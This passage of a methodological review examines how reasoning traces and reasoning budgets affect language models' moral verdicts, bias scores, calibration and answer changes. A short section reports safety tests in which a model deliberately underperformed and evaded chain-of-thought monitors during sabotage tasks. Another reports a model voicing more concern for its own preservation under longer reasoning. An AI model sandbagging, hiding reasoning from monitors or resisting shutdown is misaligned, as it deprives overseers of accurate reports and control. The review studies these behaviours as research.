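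A related finding has the same weakness. Madur tested whether verdicts changed when a scenario described different people. Each model judged ten sets of three versions, and Madur counted the sets that did not receive the same verdict throughout. With reasoning on, this number fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. It stayed at one for Claude and Gemini. Madur calls this a substantial reduction and considers reasoning mode a defensible default where fairness matters. However, the reduction amounts to only four sets, and a different verdict isn't always a fault. In one set, DeepSeek excused an unemployed parent who stole food for children who had not eaten for two days, but did not excuse a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. These versions differ in need as well as in social class, so giving both people the same verdict would be more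 consistent but not obviously fairer.

### Value choices in a larger set of scenarios

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) also switched reasoning on and off in *GYROval*, with different models and more scenarios. Their benchmark has 224 short scenarios, each with two legitimate options. The choices place a model on two scales from research on cultural values, sacred to secular and obedience to emancipation. Five models answered with reasoning traces enabled: Alice AI LLM, Mistral Medium 3.1, A-vibe, Grok 4 Fast and T-Lite. Their choices matched those without reasoning 90% to 97% of the time.

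Between 3% and 10% of choices changed, close to Madur's range of 1% to 9%. The two studies have no models in common, and the questions are about values rather than whether an act is permissible, so the similarity gives some reason to think that small changes are common when reasoning is switched on. Neither study supports the idea that reasoning regularly overturns a model's judgments on such questions.

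Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain all of the changes in GYROval. Without reasoning, most models gave nearly identical answers in 30 or more runs at temperature 0. Median consistency was about 99.5% across the panel of 20 models, which includes the five compared here. But the paper reports no consistency figure for the runs with reasoning and no confidence intervals for the comparison. The problem with temperature 0 also applies here.

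Some of the agreement between the models' choices with reasoning off and on could come from a preference for a position in the list, which reasoning might not change. Didenko and colleagues kept the two options in the same order throughout the main test, and over the whole panel, models chose the second option roughly two thirds of the time. Two otherwise unrelated sets of choices that each favoured the second option at this rate would still agree on 56% of the scenarios. The observed agreement is far higher, so the models were clearly responding to the scenarios under both settings. The researchers plan to repeat part of the test with the options reversed.

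Didenko and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not meaningfully alter the models' values as the benchmark measures them. This is reasonable for the overall scores, although opposite changes can cancel out in them. They also trained a classifier to predict each choice from a numerical representation of the reasoning trace, and it was right 85% of the time. The traces therefore contain a good deal of information about the choice, but this would be true even if the reasoning was post-hoc, and the researchers take no position on whether it was.

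### What providers return as reasoning

The comparisons so far have used only the models' answers. Madur also collected their reasoning, but it can't be compared in the same way because the returned trace (the version of the reasoning that a provider shows the user) may be the full text, a summary, or nothing.

Madur received the full reasoning text for DeepSeek and Qwen through Together AI. OpenAI returned a summary for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic returned short, summary-like text for Claude. DeepSeek's traces are long and hesitant, while Claude's are brief and orderly. This difference comes partly from how much each model wrote and partly from what happened to the text afterwards.

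Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current guide for developers, states that users never receive the raw chain of thought. The readable text is a summary written by a different model. The reasoning model never sees this summary, and it has no effect on the answer. Anthropic charges for all the tokens of the original reasoning, so the bill shows how long the trace was. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the summary are more detailed than the rest. The average trace in Madur's test had only 33 tokens, so those lines may have covered most of it, but the user can't check how close the text was to the original.

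On newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the reasoning field is empty unless the developer asks for a summary. These models may refuse if a user asks them to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Some recent models, including Opus 5.5, don't let anyone switch thinking off, so Madur's comparison would be impossible on them. An experimenter could only compare different levels of effort.

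OpenAI does not currently expose raw reasoning tokens for its hosted models. It reports how many the model used and provides a summary of the reasoning only on request. Its sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question", and a first-person summary like this is easy to mistake for the reasoning itself. OpenAI also publishes open-weight models called gpt-oss, which people can run on their own computers. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the raw reasoning is available for these models.

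Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a summary that may be empty, for instance if the model did little reasoning, and an encrypted record that is always present. Google also says the thinking level applies to the raw thoughts, not the summary, so a longer summary doesn't necessarily mean more reasoning. DeepSeek returns the chain of thought in a separate field from the answer.

The policy can change from one version of a model to the next. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. If a researcher compared the two and found less hesitation in the newer traces, the newer model might have reasoned more decisively, or the summarising model might have left out the hesitation. The summary could omit the word "wait" even if the model had generated it many times.

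### Comparing framework labels with keywords

Madur's comparison of labels and traces shows how misleading this can be. Madur listed words and phrases for each framework, such as "outcome" and "greatest good" for utilitarianism and "duty" and "mere means" for deontology. A program counted these terms in each returned trace and checked whether the framework with the most matches was the one the model had named in its answer. The comparison excluded traces that contained none of the terms.

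| Model | What the provider returned | Traces with a keyword | Matching label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | summary-like text | 25 of 286 | 24% (8–40) |
| GPT-5.5 | summary | 91 of 200 | 58% (48–68) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | summary | 264 of 265 | 90% (87–94) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | full text | 298 of 298 | 92% (89–95) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | full text | 296 of 296 | 92% (89–95) |

Madur warns against reading the last column as a ranking of honesty and concluding that Claude names one ethical theory while reasoning with another. Claude's 24% is 6 matches among 25 traces, and those 25 are fewer than one in ten of the traces it returned. The rest used ordinary language, such as "respecting the person's autonomy", which a philosopher might well call deontological but which contains none of the listed words.

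The length of the reasoning also matters. A 33-token trace has room for perhaps one listed word, and if that word is a stray "outcome", the program classifies the trace as utilitarian. Qwen's traces averaged 2,639 tokens, enough to name several theories and settle on one. Long traces may also contain a draft of the answer, including the label, because the prompt asked the model to choose from a list of frameworks. The program would then be comparing the final label with an earlier copy of it, which could account for part of the 92%.

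Summarising alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemini's traces were also summaries and still matched 90% of the time. But it does affect the keyword count. If a summarising model replaces "duty" with "obligation", the program misses a keyword that was in the original reasoning, and the score reflects the summariser's word choice instead of that of the model that made the decision.

The rate of matches expected by chance also differs between models. Gemini labelled about 59% of its answers utilitarian, so a program that called every trace utilitarian would match its labels about 59% of the time. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning on, the same program would match about 34% of the time. Madur's program also breaks ties by the order of the frameworks in its list, which starts with utilitarian. Madur has not checked the program's classifications against human judgments.

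Even a fair version of this test would measure only whether a model's trace agrees with the label it chooses, not whether either faithfully reflects how the model reached its verdict. A model could write a utilitarian trace and then choose the label "utilitarian" even if its verdict depended on something that appears in neither.

A more useful comparison would be to have a separate model summarise the full DeepSeek and Qwen traces in the released data, then run the same keyword count on both versions. If agreement fell from 92% to, say, 60%, the summaries alone would account for the drop. This would give a rough idea of how much of the gap between models could arise after the reasoning was finished. Cutting the full traces to 33 tokens would similarly test the effect of length.

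### When the full trace is available

Access to the raw text would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI can read its models' full reasoning and uses it to monitor them for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that this monitoring works less well for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

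The evidence comes largely from adversarial tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors. Astra deliberately underperformed in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors when OpenAI asked it to carry out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. It therefore suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because Astra would have to write out more of its work on harder ones. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, although its reasoning trace is less revealing.

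These tests did not involve moral dilemmas, and being able to hide reasoning when instructed does not show that Astra hides it when a user asks about a broken promise. But moral verdicts seem to need little written reasoning, at least for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which used fewer than 100 tokens on average in Madur's test. A model can leave a lot out of such a short trace without getting the answer wrong.

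The change also affects comparisons between full traces. Suppose a researcher gave Sol and Astra the same dilemmas, read both full chains of thought, and found that Astra mentioned the user's apparent preference less often. The preference might have influenced Astra less, or Astra might only have been less likely to write about it. To find out, the researcher would have to change the user's apparent preference and see whether the verdicts change with it.

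## Decision problems under four reasoning budgets

Madur compared only reasoning off with reasoning on, and some of the models reasoned very briefly, so more reasoning might have changed more verdicts. A dose-response design, from pharmacology, tests this by giving several doses, here amounts of reasoning, and checking whether the effect grows. A trend across doses is better evidence than one on/off difference because an effect that came only from switching reasoning on, for example because the prompt changed, would appear at the lowest dose and then stay constant.

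Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used this design to test whether reasoning weakens six well-known biases. Psychologists often attribute these biases to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower deliberation can override. If a model's written reasoning works like human deliberation, more of it should reduce the biases.

The test used 30 short management decisions, five for each bias, from the 30,000 in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Kraishan ran four reasoning models (versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3) with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, and also tested three non-reasoning counterparts from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each model answered every version of every question ten times per setting at temperature 1.0, for 12,350 calls in total.

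### What the bias score measures

Each question has two versions that differ in a detail that should not affect the choice. In one example from Malberg and colleagues, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company decides what share of a budget to spend promoting a new service on social media. The 11 options run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The second version starts with an extra question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one, which psychologists call anchoring.

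Kraishan computes the bias score as

s = k · (μT − μC) / (n − 1)

where μC is the average option number over ten runs of the plain version, μT is the same average for the altered version, and n is the number of options. The factor k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of humans. If a model's answers average option 6 (50%) without the anchor and option 7.6 (66%) with it, the score is 1.6/10, or 0.16. This is about the average that Kraishan found for anchoring.

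The score therefore measures how sensitive a model is to an irrelevant feature of the prompt and does not compare an initial answer with a final one. Suppose the same model, with reasoning on, averages 30% without the anchor and 46% with it. Both averages have fallen by 20 percentage points, but the score is still 0.16. The bias curve can stay flat even when the model's stance changes a lot. A falling curve would show that the anchor had lost influence, but the model's view of the right budget might not have changed.

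Kraishan also analyses the absolute value of the score, |s|. Rerun noise inflates |s| because chance differences in either direction count as bias. If single answers on an 11-point scale vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 options, |s| will average about 0.05 even when the anchor has no effect. Reasoning could therefore raise |s| just by making the answers more variable.

### Requested ceilings and realised tokens

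Kraishan recorded how many reasoning tokens each call used. The averages bear little relation to the ceilings:

| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

All the calls went through OpenRouter, which gives developers one interface to many providers' models. According to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, the service passes a token ceiling directly to Claude but converts it into an effort level for OpenAI's models, which don't accept a ceiling. GPT-5.1 evidently did the same amount of reasoning at all three positive ceilings. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ignored the ceiling. They reasoned even when it was zero, and when it was 1,024 tokens, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded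 it. Kraishan excluded these two models' zero-ceiling runs and used the models' non-reasoning counterparts as the baseline.

The highest ceiling was eight times the lowest positive one, but the number of reasoning tokens actually used grew by only 42% for Claude, 9% for Qwen3, 4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 2% for GPT-5.1. Because GPT-5.1 did almost the same amount of reasoning at every positive ceiling, a flat curve of its results against the ceilings would not show that more reasoning makes no difference. The curve would be flat even if reasoning had a strong effect.

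The mismatch also occurs when the prompt requests a specific length. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Quadrupling the requested length increased the actual length only 1.7-fold. Accuracy was flat across the budgets, but this is evidence only about the narrower range of lengths the model actually used.

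*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested four reasoning models with requested budgets from 256 to 16,384 tokens. Switching thinking on changed the paper's bias index considerably, from 0.28 to 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.6, but the index varied by at most 0.05 across budgets within thinking mode. The paper calls the budget "essentially a no-op". However, two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, belong to families that, according to OpenRouter, convert a requested token count into a coarser reasoning level. Unless such models actually used more tokens as the requested budget rose, their flat results don't show that additional reasoning has no effect.

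Using realised tokens as the dose solves this problem but creates another. The experimenter sets the ceiling, but the number of tokens used depends on the model and the question. If harder questions lead to both longer traces and more biased answers, bias will appear to rise with reasoning even if reasoning has no effect on it. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one set-up, they varied the requested budget and plotted results against the average length each request produced. In another, they requested no particular length, sampled five responses to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest. Ranking within a question controls for differences in difficulty between questions. However, an early mistake in a trace could still cause both its extra length and its answer.

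The best approach is probably to assign the budgets, measure how much they change the number of tokens the model actually uses, and judge any effect against that change. Even then, the budget might affect the answer directly. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* says that the budget figure is inserted into Claude's prompt, so two budgets give the model slightly different contexts even if it reasons for the same length. The guide also describes the budget as a target and says Claude may stop well before reaching it. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject token budgets and take effort levels instead, and they may skip thinking on easy questions.

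### Bias with more reasoning

Kraishan compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used and found no reliable fall in |s| as token use increased for any of the four reasoning models. Claude's slope was +0.003 per doubling of tokens, with a 95% interval of about −0.004 to +0.009, calculated from the published test statistic.

Claude is the only model whose amount of reasoning varied to any extent across the positive ceilings, but most of its slope reflects whether reasoning was on at all. Kraishan measured the dose as log₂(tokens + 1), so the step from 0 to 437 tokens counts as 8.8 doublings and the step from 437 to 620 as half a doubling. Kraishan acknowledges that GPT-5.1's slope is in effect an on/off comparison, and Claude's largely is too. The result is fairly informative as an on/off comparison, because the interval rules out a fall in |s| of more than about 0.03 over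 the full range, and average magnitudes in the other three families were between 0.24 and 0.30. The result provides very little information about whether the effect of 600 tokens differs from that of 400.

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered a wider range, with averages per question and setting of about 700 to 2,800 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 and about 500 to 3,400 for Qwen3. But the ceilings hardly changed how long these models reasoned, so most of that range must come from differences between questions and from chance. Their flat slopes are therefore weaker evidence than the token counts suggest. There is also no evidence for any model beyond about 3,400 tokens, although reasoning models can generate many times more on difficult problems.

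Comparing each reasoning model with its non-reasoning baseline also showed no benefit. Averaged over the four families, |s| was 0.031 higher with reasoning, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the two models have different weights, so even a larger difference would not isolate the effect of reasoning.

Anchoring persisted throughout, with an average score of +0.163 and a positive score in all seven models. Kraishan also instructed the models to restate every number in the question before answering. This lowered the score on all five anchoring questions, but only by 0.015 on average (p = 0.057). Kraishan contrasts this with reasoning, which did not reduce anchoring at any length tested. I put little weight on the contrast, because the reduction is less than a tenth of the anchoring effect and is not statistically significant.

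If an arbitrary number shifts the model's preferred budget at every amount of reasoning tested, the reasoned answer depends on irrelevant details of the question, just as the immediate answer does. There is then little reason to treat the reasoned answer as the model's underlying preference.

The framing result is harder to interpret. Framing questions describe the same facts as either gains or losses, and the models' answers shifted in the opposite direction from what is expected of people, with an average score of −0.336. The earlier *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and found behaviour consistent with the human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Kraishan argues that reports of reasoning models resisting framing are compatible with a shift the other way, since an analysis that looks only for the human pattern can miss a reversal.

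The reversal appears in all seven models, and Kraishan argues that the choice of questions alone would not produce such agreement. But all seven answered the same five framing questions, so a peculiarity of those questions, or a wrong sign for k, could affect them all in the same way. With five questions per bias, the statistical test has only four degrees of freedom. Framing and anchoring passed it, but the reversals of escalation of commitment, confirmation bias and loss aversion did not.

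The loss-aversion questions may also fail to measure sensitivity to irrelevant details, which is what the score is meant to capture. Their average score was −0.586, the furthest from zero in the study, with an interval from −0.914 to +0.031. Kraishan suggests that an agent who maximises expected value would produce this reversal. If so, the two versions must differ in something relevant to the choice.

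### When more reasoning can be checked against an answer

Mathematics problems can be used to test whether answers improve as reasoning gets longer. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two open 32-billion-parameter models at reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, in steps of 500. If a model began to finish early, the software added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning, and it ended the reasoning at the limit. The models therefore used nearly the requested number of tokens, so this method controls the amount of reasoning much better than setting only an upper limit.

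They counted the flips between consecutive budgets, separating those towards the correct answer from those away from it. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 competition problems, they report:

| Budget in tokens | Flips to the correct answer | Flips away from it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 118 | 38 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 87 | 52 | 46.5% |
| 6,000 | 67 | 58 | 50.2% |
| 8,000 | 43 | 61 | 53.8% |
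| 12,000 | 24 | 79 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 11 | 83 | 54.9% |

Flips towards the correct answer outnumber flips away from it at low budgets, and this reverses at about 7,000 tokens, but the exact crossover is doubtful. Zhou and colleagues state that each row counts all flips from that budget up to 16,000 tokens. If so, the numbers could not grow further down the table, because a flip that occurs after 12,000 tokens also occurs after 2,000. If each row instead counts only the flips near that budget, accuracy should have fallen between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, but it rose by two points. The later fall of 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60.

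Other evidence supports the more general point that models can lose correct answers when they reason for longer. Gema and colleagues gave models very easy counting questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and inserted irrelevant mathematical statements. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its traces grew longer. In their traces, the models tried to use all the information in the question, including the irrelevant parts.

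Zhou and colleagues read 80 of the flips away from a correct answer and concluded that in 67.5% of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected that answer. In one case the model found the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens the trace contained "Wait, I should double-check", and the answer had become 198. The experimenters' software added "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop, so some of these apparent changes of mind may have begun with a word the model did not choose.

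To check whether the forcing caused the problem, they also examined 312 responses that ran past 8,000 tokens without it. Beyond 10,000 tokens, the ratio of flips away from the correct answer to flips towards it was 1.31 in these responses, compared with 1.42 under forcing. The longer unforced responses were also less accurate, but they tended to come from harder problems, so this does not show that the extra reasoning did harm.

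On a moral or political question, we could count the flips but not sort them into corrections and mistakes. Suppose the answer to the promise question is "permissible" after 500 tokens, "impermissible" after 4,000 and "permissible" again after 12,000. Someone who takes the last answer as the model's real view assumes that longer reasoning on this question works like the early stages of a mathematics problem, when most flips are improvements. It could equally work like Claude's reasoning about the apple and the orange, with the trace bringing in more and more irrelevant details, which a reader could easily mistake for careful weighing. Each answer is information about the model's stance at that length of reasoning, and length alone is no reason to prefer one of them.

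Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned for longer. They suggest that longer reasoning may amplify such tendencies, but it could also reveal a concern that doesn't show in short answers. We can't tell from the increase alone which description is right, because there is no correct answer that the model should have been approaching.

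### Whether stated confidence shows conviction

The model's stated confidence might show which answer is its real view, even if the length of its reasoning doesn't. If it states 70% confidence in a verdict after a short trace and 95% after a long one, it seems to have become more convinced.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt this. In the paper's model, the first tokens of a trace commit it to a hypothesis, and each later token is more likely to support that hypothesis than to contradict it. Stated confidence rises with the trace's internal consistency. Because the initial hypothesis determines whether the answer is right, longer reasoning increases confidence but not accuracy. This result follows from assumptions that rule out a change of hypothesis, and the authors acknowledge that real models can revise their hypotheses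 during reasoning.

Their measurements do not show this pattern. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions and asked for four levels of reasoning, from a direct answer to a full solution that explores several approaches. They then asked the model how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean confidence in this table comes from adding the published gap between confidence and accuracy to the accuracy:

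| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% |

Confidence was close to the maximum before the model reasoned, so it had almost no room to rise. Accuracy rose by up to 28 points with reasoning, and the model was most overconfident without it. Stated confidence in this test was therefore nearly the same whether the model was right half the time or three quarters of the time.

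Hiremath and Hiremath nevertheless report that calibration was worst with light reasoning. They base this on the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average cannot be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. They report an error of 0.044 and an overall gap of 0.493 for the condition with no reasoning, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

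The budgets in this experiment were also only instructions in the prompt. The paper equates them with roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens but does not report how many tokens the model generated, so it is unclear how much the amount of reasoning changed. Only 42% of responses contained a usable answer and confidence rating. If the model was less likely to give a number when it was unsure, the usable responses would overstate its confidence. A larger Llama model answered only without reasoning, so its results provide no evidence about the effect of longer traces.

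Other studies differ on the direction of the effect. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) compared the confidence levels that Gemini 2.5 Flash and experts assigned to climate statements. The model's overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% as the requested budget increased from 0 to 384 tokens. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration improved as reasoning progressed, but forcing the models to continue by adding "Wait," did not necessarily improve it further. Higher confidence after longer reasoning can therefore accompany better or worse judgment.

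For a question without a correct answer, researchers can instead compare stated confidence with how often the model repeats its verdict. In the earlier example, 52% of traces ended firmly in "permissible" and 48% in "impermissible". Even if every trace ended with a stated confidence of 95%, a second run would give the same verdict only about half the time.

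## Cutting the reasoning short to track the answer

Comparing complete runs can show that two answers differ, but not where in the reasoning the difference arose. Forced answering examines a single run more closely. For the promise question it would work like this:

1. Let the model reason to the end, and save the trace.
2. Start again from the same question, but supply only the first sentence of the saved trace. Add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, such as "The act is".
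3. Record how the model completes the answer, or the probabilities of "permissible" and "impermissible".
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.
5. Do the same with no sentences at all, which gives an initial answer with reasoning mode on and an empty trace.

The result is a sequence of answers, one for each point at which the experimenter cut the trace.

The method comes from Lanham and colleagues, who tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged only four sentences. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra problems. The changes were not always improvements. Answers on a logical reasoning test depended on the trace more than answers on any other set except algebra, but accuracy rose only from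 42% to 43%.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They suggest that a more capable model can often predict the answer without the reasoning, so writing the reasoning out has less effect on its answer.

### Counting the changes in a sequence

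Researchers have since applied the method to reasoning models, whose traces are far longer. With so many cuts, the forced answer often flips back and forth, and the results depend on which changes the researchers count. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, use four measures:

- An answer switch is any difference between two neighbouring answers in the sequence.
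- A transient flip is a departure that lasts for at most k answers before the earlier answer returns. They set k to 3.
- The last switch is the point after which the answer never changes again.
- Hold-for-k smoothing ignores a new answer until it has appeared k times in a row.

Suppose that a question has four options, A to D, and the trace has eight sentences:

| Sentences supplied | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
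|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | A | A | B | A | A | D | D | D | D |
| Smoothed, k = 3 | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | D | D |

The raw sequence has three switches: from A to B, back to A, and from A to D. The single B is a transient flip. After smoothing, only the switch from A to D remains. (The published formula does not give the smoothed sequence a starting value, so the table starts from the first forced answer.)

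Smoothing removes the brief fluctuation, but it also records the real switch two sentences late because D has to appear three times before it counts. A switch in the last two sentences is never recorded. If this trace had ended after the sixth sentence, the model's final answer would have been D, but the smoothed sequence would contain only A.

### How often answers changed in Qwen3 models

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, changed its answer on only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model generated 760 more tokens on average. They conclude that much of the reasoning is explanation written after the decision.

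These figures combine four quite different tasks. In two of them the model answered multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems with a numeric answer. In the other two it wrote a query for a search tool or chose one tool from a list. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B before and after smoothing:

| Task | Traces | Answer changed, raw → smoothed | Mean switches per trace, raw → smoothed | Mean tokens after last switch, raw → smoothed |
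|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1,000 | 41.4% → 33.0% | 3.59 → 0.61 | 555 → 867 |
| Numeric answer | 500 | 80.6% → 76.5% | 7.15 → 1.64 | 847 → 1,193 |
| Search query | 1,000 | 46.5% → 37.0% | 0.85 → 0.41 | 148 → 107 |
| Tool selection | 1,000 | 2.3% → 1.2% | 0.21 → 0.02 | 647 → 856 |

The paper does not state whether its two headline figures use raw or smoothed sequences, but both are closer to the values calculated from smoothed sequences. Weighting each task by its number of traces gives an average of 31.3% of queries with a change after smoothing and 37.3% before. The simple average of the four token counts is 756 after smoothing and 549 before. The two figures therefore seem to use different kinds of average.

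The 32% is an average across tasks where the answer almost never changed and tasks where it usually did. "Decide early" is a good description of how the model chose tools, but not of how it did mathematics. Even after smoothing, the answer changed on about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When Datta and colleagues removed all the reasoning, accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points on these problems and about 15 on the multiple-choice questions.

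The paper's formula should count a trace with no switch in full, since all its tokens come after the answer was settled. But 97.7% of the raw tool-selection sequences had no switch, and the paper reports that only 41.3% of tokens on this task came after the last switch. The 760-token average must therefore leave out traces without a switch. The smoothed figure for tool selection makes up a quarter of that average but rests on only about 12 traces out of 1,000.

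Some text will follow the last switch even if the model does not settle early. A single switch at a random place leaves half the trace after it on average. For search queries, traces with any smoothed switch had about 1.1 of them, and 45% of the tokens came after the last one, about what random placement would produce. Numeric answers do seem to settle earlier than random placement would predict. Traces with a switch had about 2.1, and 52% of the tokens came after the last one, while random placement would leave roughly a third, or somewhat more because the number of switches varies.

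Researchers can also identify the last switch only in hindsight. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem halfway through its trace, then checks the calculation and finds no mistake. The forced answer stays the same during the check, so the check counts as coming after the decision. But the check could have changed the answer if the model had found a mistake, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the text was only an explanation.

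Datta and colleagues tested directly how much of the later text the model needed, using a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) to decide when to stop. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, this saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than two points. They also write that a probe trained on all the tasks could save 1,000 tokens on numeric questions with a loss of roughly 4%, but their results table shows a loss of 19 points when 1,048 tokens were saved. The model could do without a moderate amount of the reasoning, but on mathematics the losses grew quickly when more was cut.

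### How training affects reliance on reasoning

The average also hides large differences in the results of Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate another model's reasoning changed 65% of their initial answers, compared with about a quarter for other models. Their accuracy figures for three 32-billion-parameter models, with a forced answer before any reasoning and then with the full trace, help to explain this:

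| Model | Training | Common-sense questions | Analytical puzzles from a law school admission test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 87% → 86% | 34% → 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 85% → 84% | 32% → 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of a reasoning model | 19% → 86% | 37% → 80% |

Qwen3-32B gained nothing from reasoning on the common-sense questions. It gained 57 points on the puzzles, so the reasoning must have changed its answer on at least 57% of them. A model may therefore have a low average rate of change because it needed little reasoning for most of the test questions, not because it ignores its reasoning in general.

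The imitating model scored 19% on common-sense questions, about what random guessing among five options would give. It probably had the knowledge to do better, since an instruction-tuned model of the same size and family scored 87%. Most likely, it had learned always to reason first and gave a nearly arbitrary letter when the experimenters prevented this. A random choice among five options will differ from the final answer 80% of the time, so these changes do not show that the reasoning overturned a position. The model may not have had one. The problem does not affect every task, since the same model scored 86% on reading comprehension questions both before and after reasoning.

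Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that, on questions without planted hints, the probability of the final answer stayed nearly flat while instruction-tuned models reasoned through most tasks, although it moved more on difficult science questions. It was often flat in Qwen3-32B too. In QwQ-32B, another model trained to reason with reinforcement learning, the probability sometimes shifted noticeably while the answer stayed the same. In the imitating models it often rose sharply near the end, frequently on the last step. Hold-for-3 smoothing could remove these late rises.

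Late changes also occur when a model has to choose a strategy. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), an imitating model played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five types of opponent, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies the model's previous move. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers read the probabilities of the model's answers to two questions: what kind of opponent it faced, and what it would do next.

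The model's belief about an opponent that always defects settled at a median of 29% of the way through the trace. For the copying opponent, which is harder to recognise, the median was 88%. The choice to cooperate or defect settled only at 98%. Part of this delay may come from the criterion, which requires the probabilities to stop changing, not just the answer. But beliefs about easy opponents settled much earlier by the same criterion, so the result is evidence against a general claim that models decide early.

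The researchers also looked at rounds against the copying opponent in which the model ended up with the wrong belief about it. In 94.6% of these, the model had given the correct answer earlier in the trace, which they describe as retracting a correct belief. But if one forced answer is enough to count, a brief switch to the right answer would qualify, and a long trace has many points where one could occur. Smoothing the same sequences would show how many of the retractions concern a belief that the model had held for several sentences.

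### What a forced answer measures

A trace that stops in the middle of an argument is an unusual input, and the answer may be partly a response to the interruption. The choice of prompt also matters, because some models try to continue reasoning instead of answering. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which also compares forced answers with probes, used the prompts that most often made each model reply immediately with one of the option letters.

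*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) leaves out such continuations so that a resumed calculation does not count as an immediate answer. This is sensible, but it may remove the cuts where the model was least ready to answer, which could make the remaining answers look more settled than the model was. The paper also distinguishes between available and committed answers. An answer is available if the model can give it when asked at that point, and committed if it stays the same at every later cut. If the model answers "permissible" after two sentences about the promise, that answer is available, but only the later cuts can show whether it was committed.

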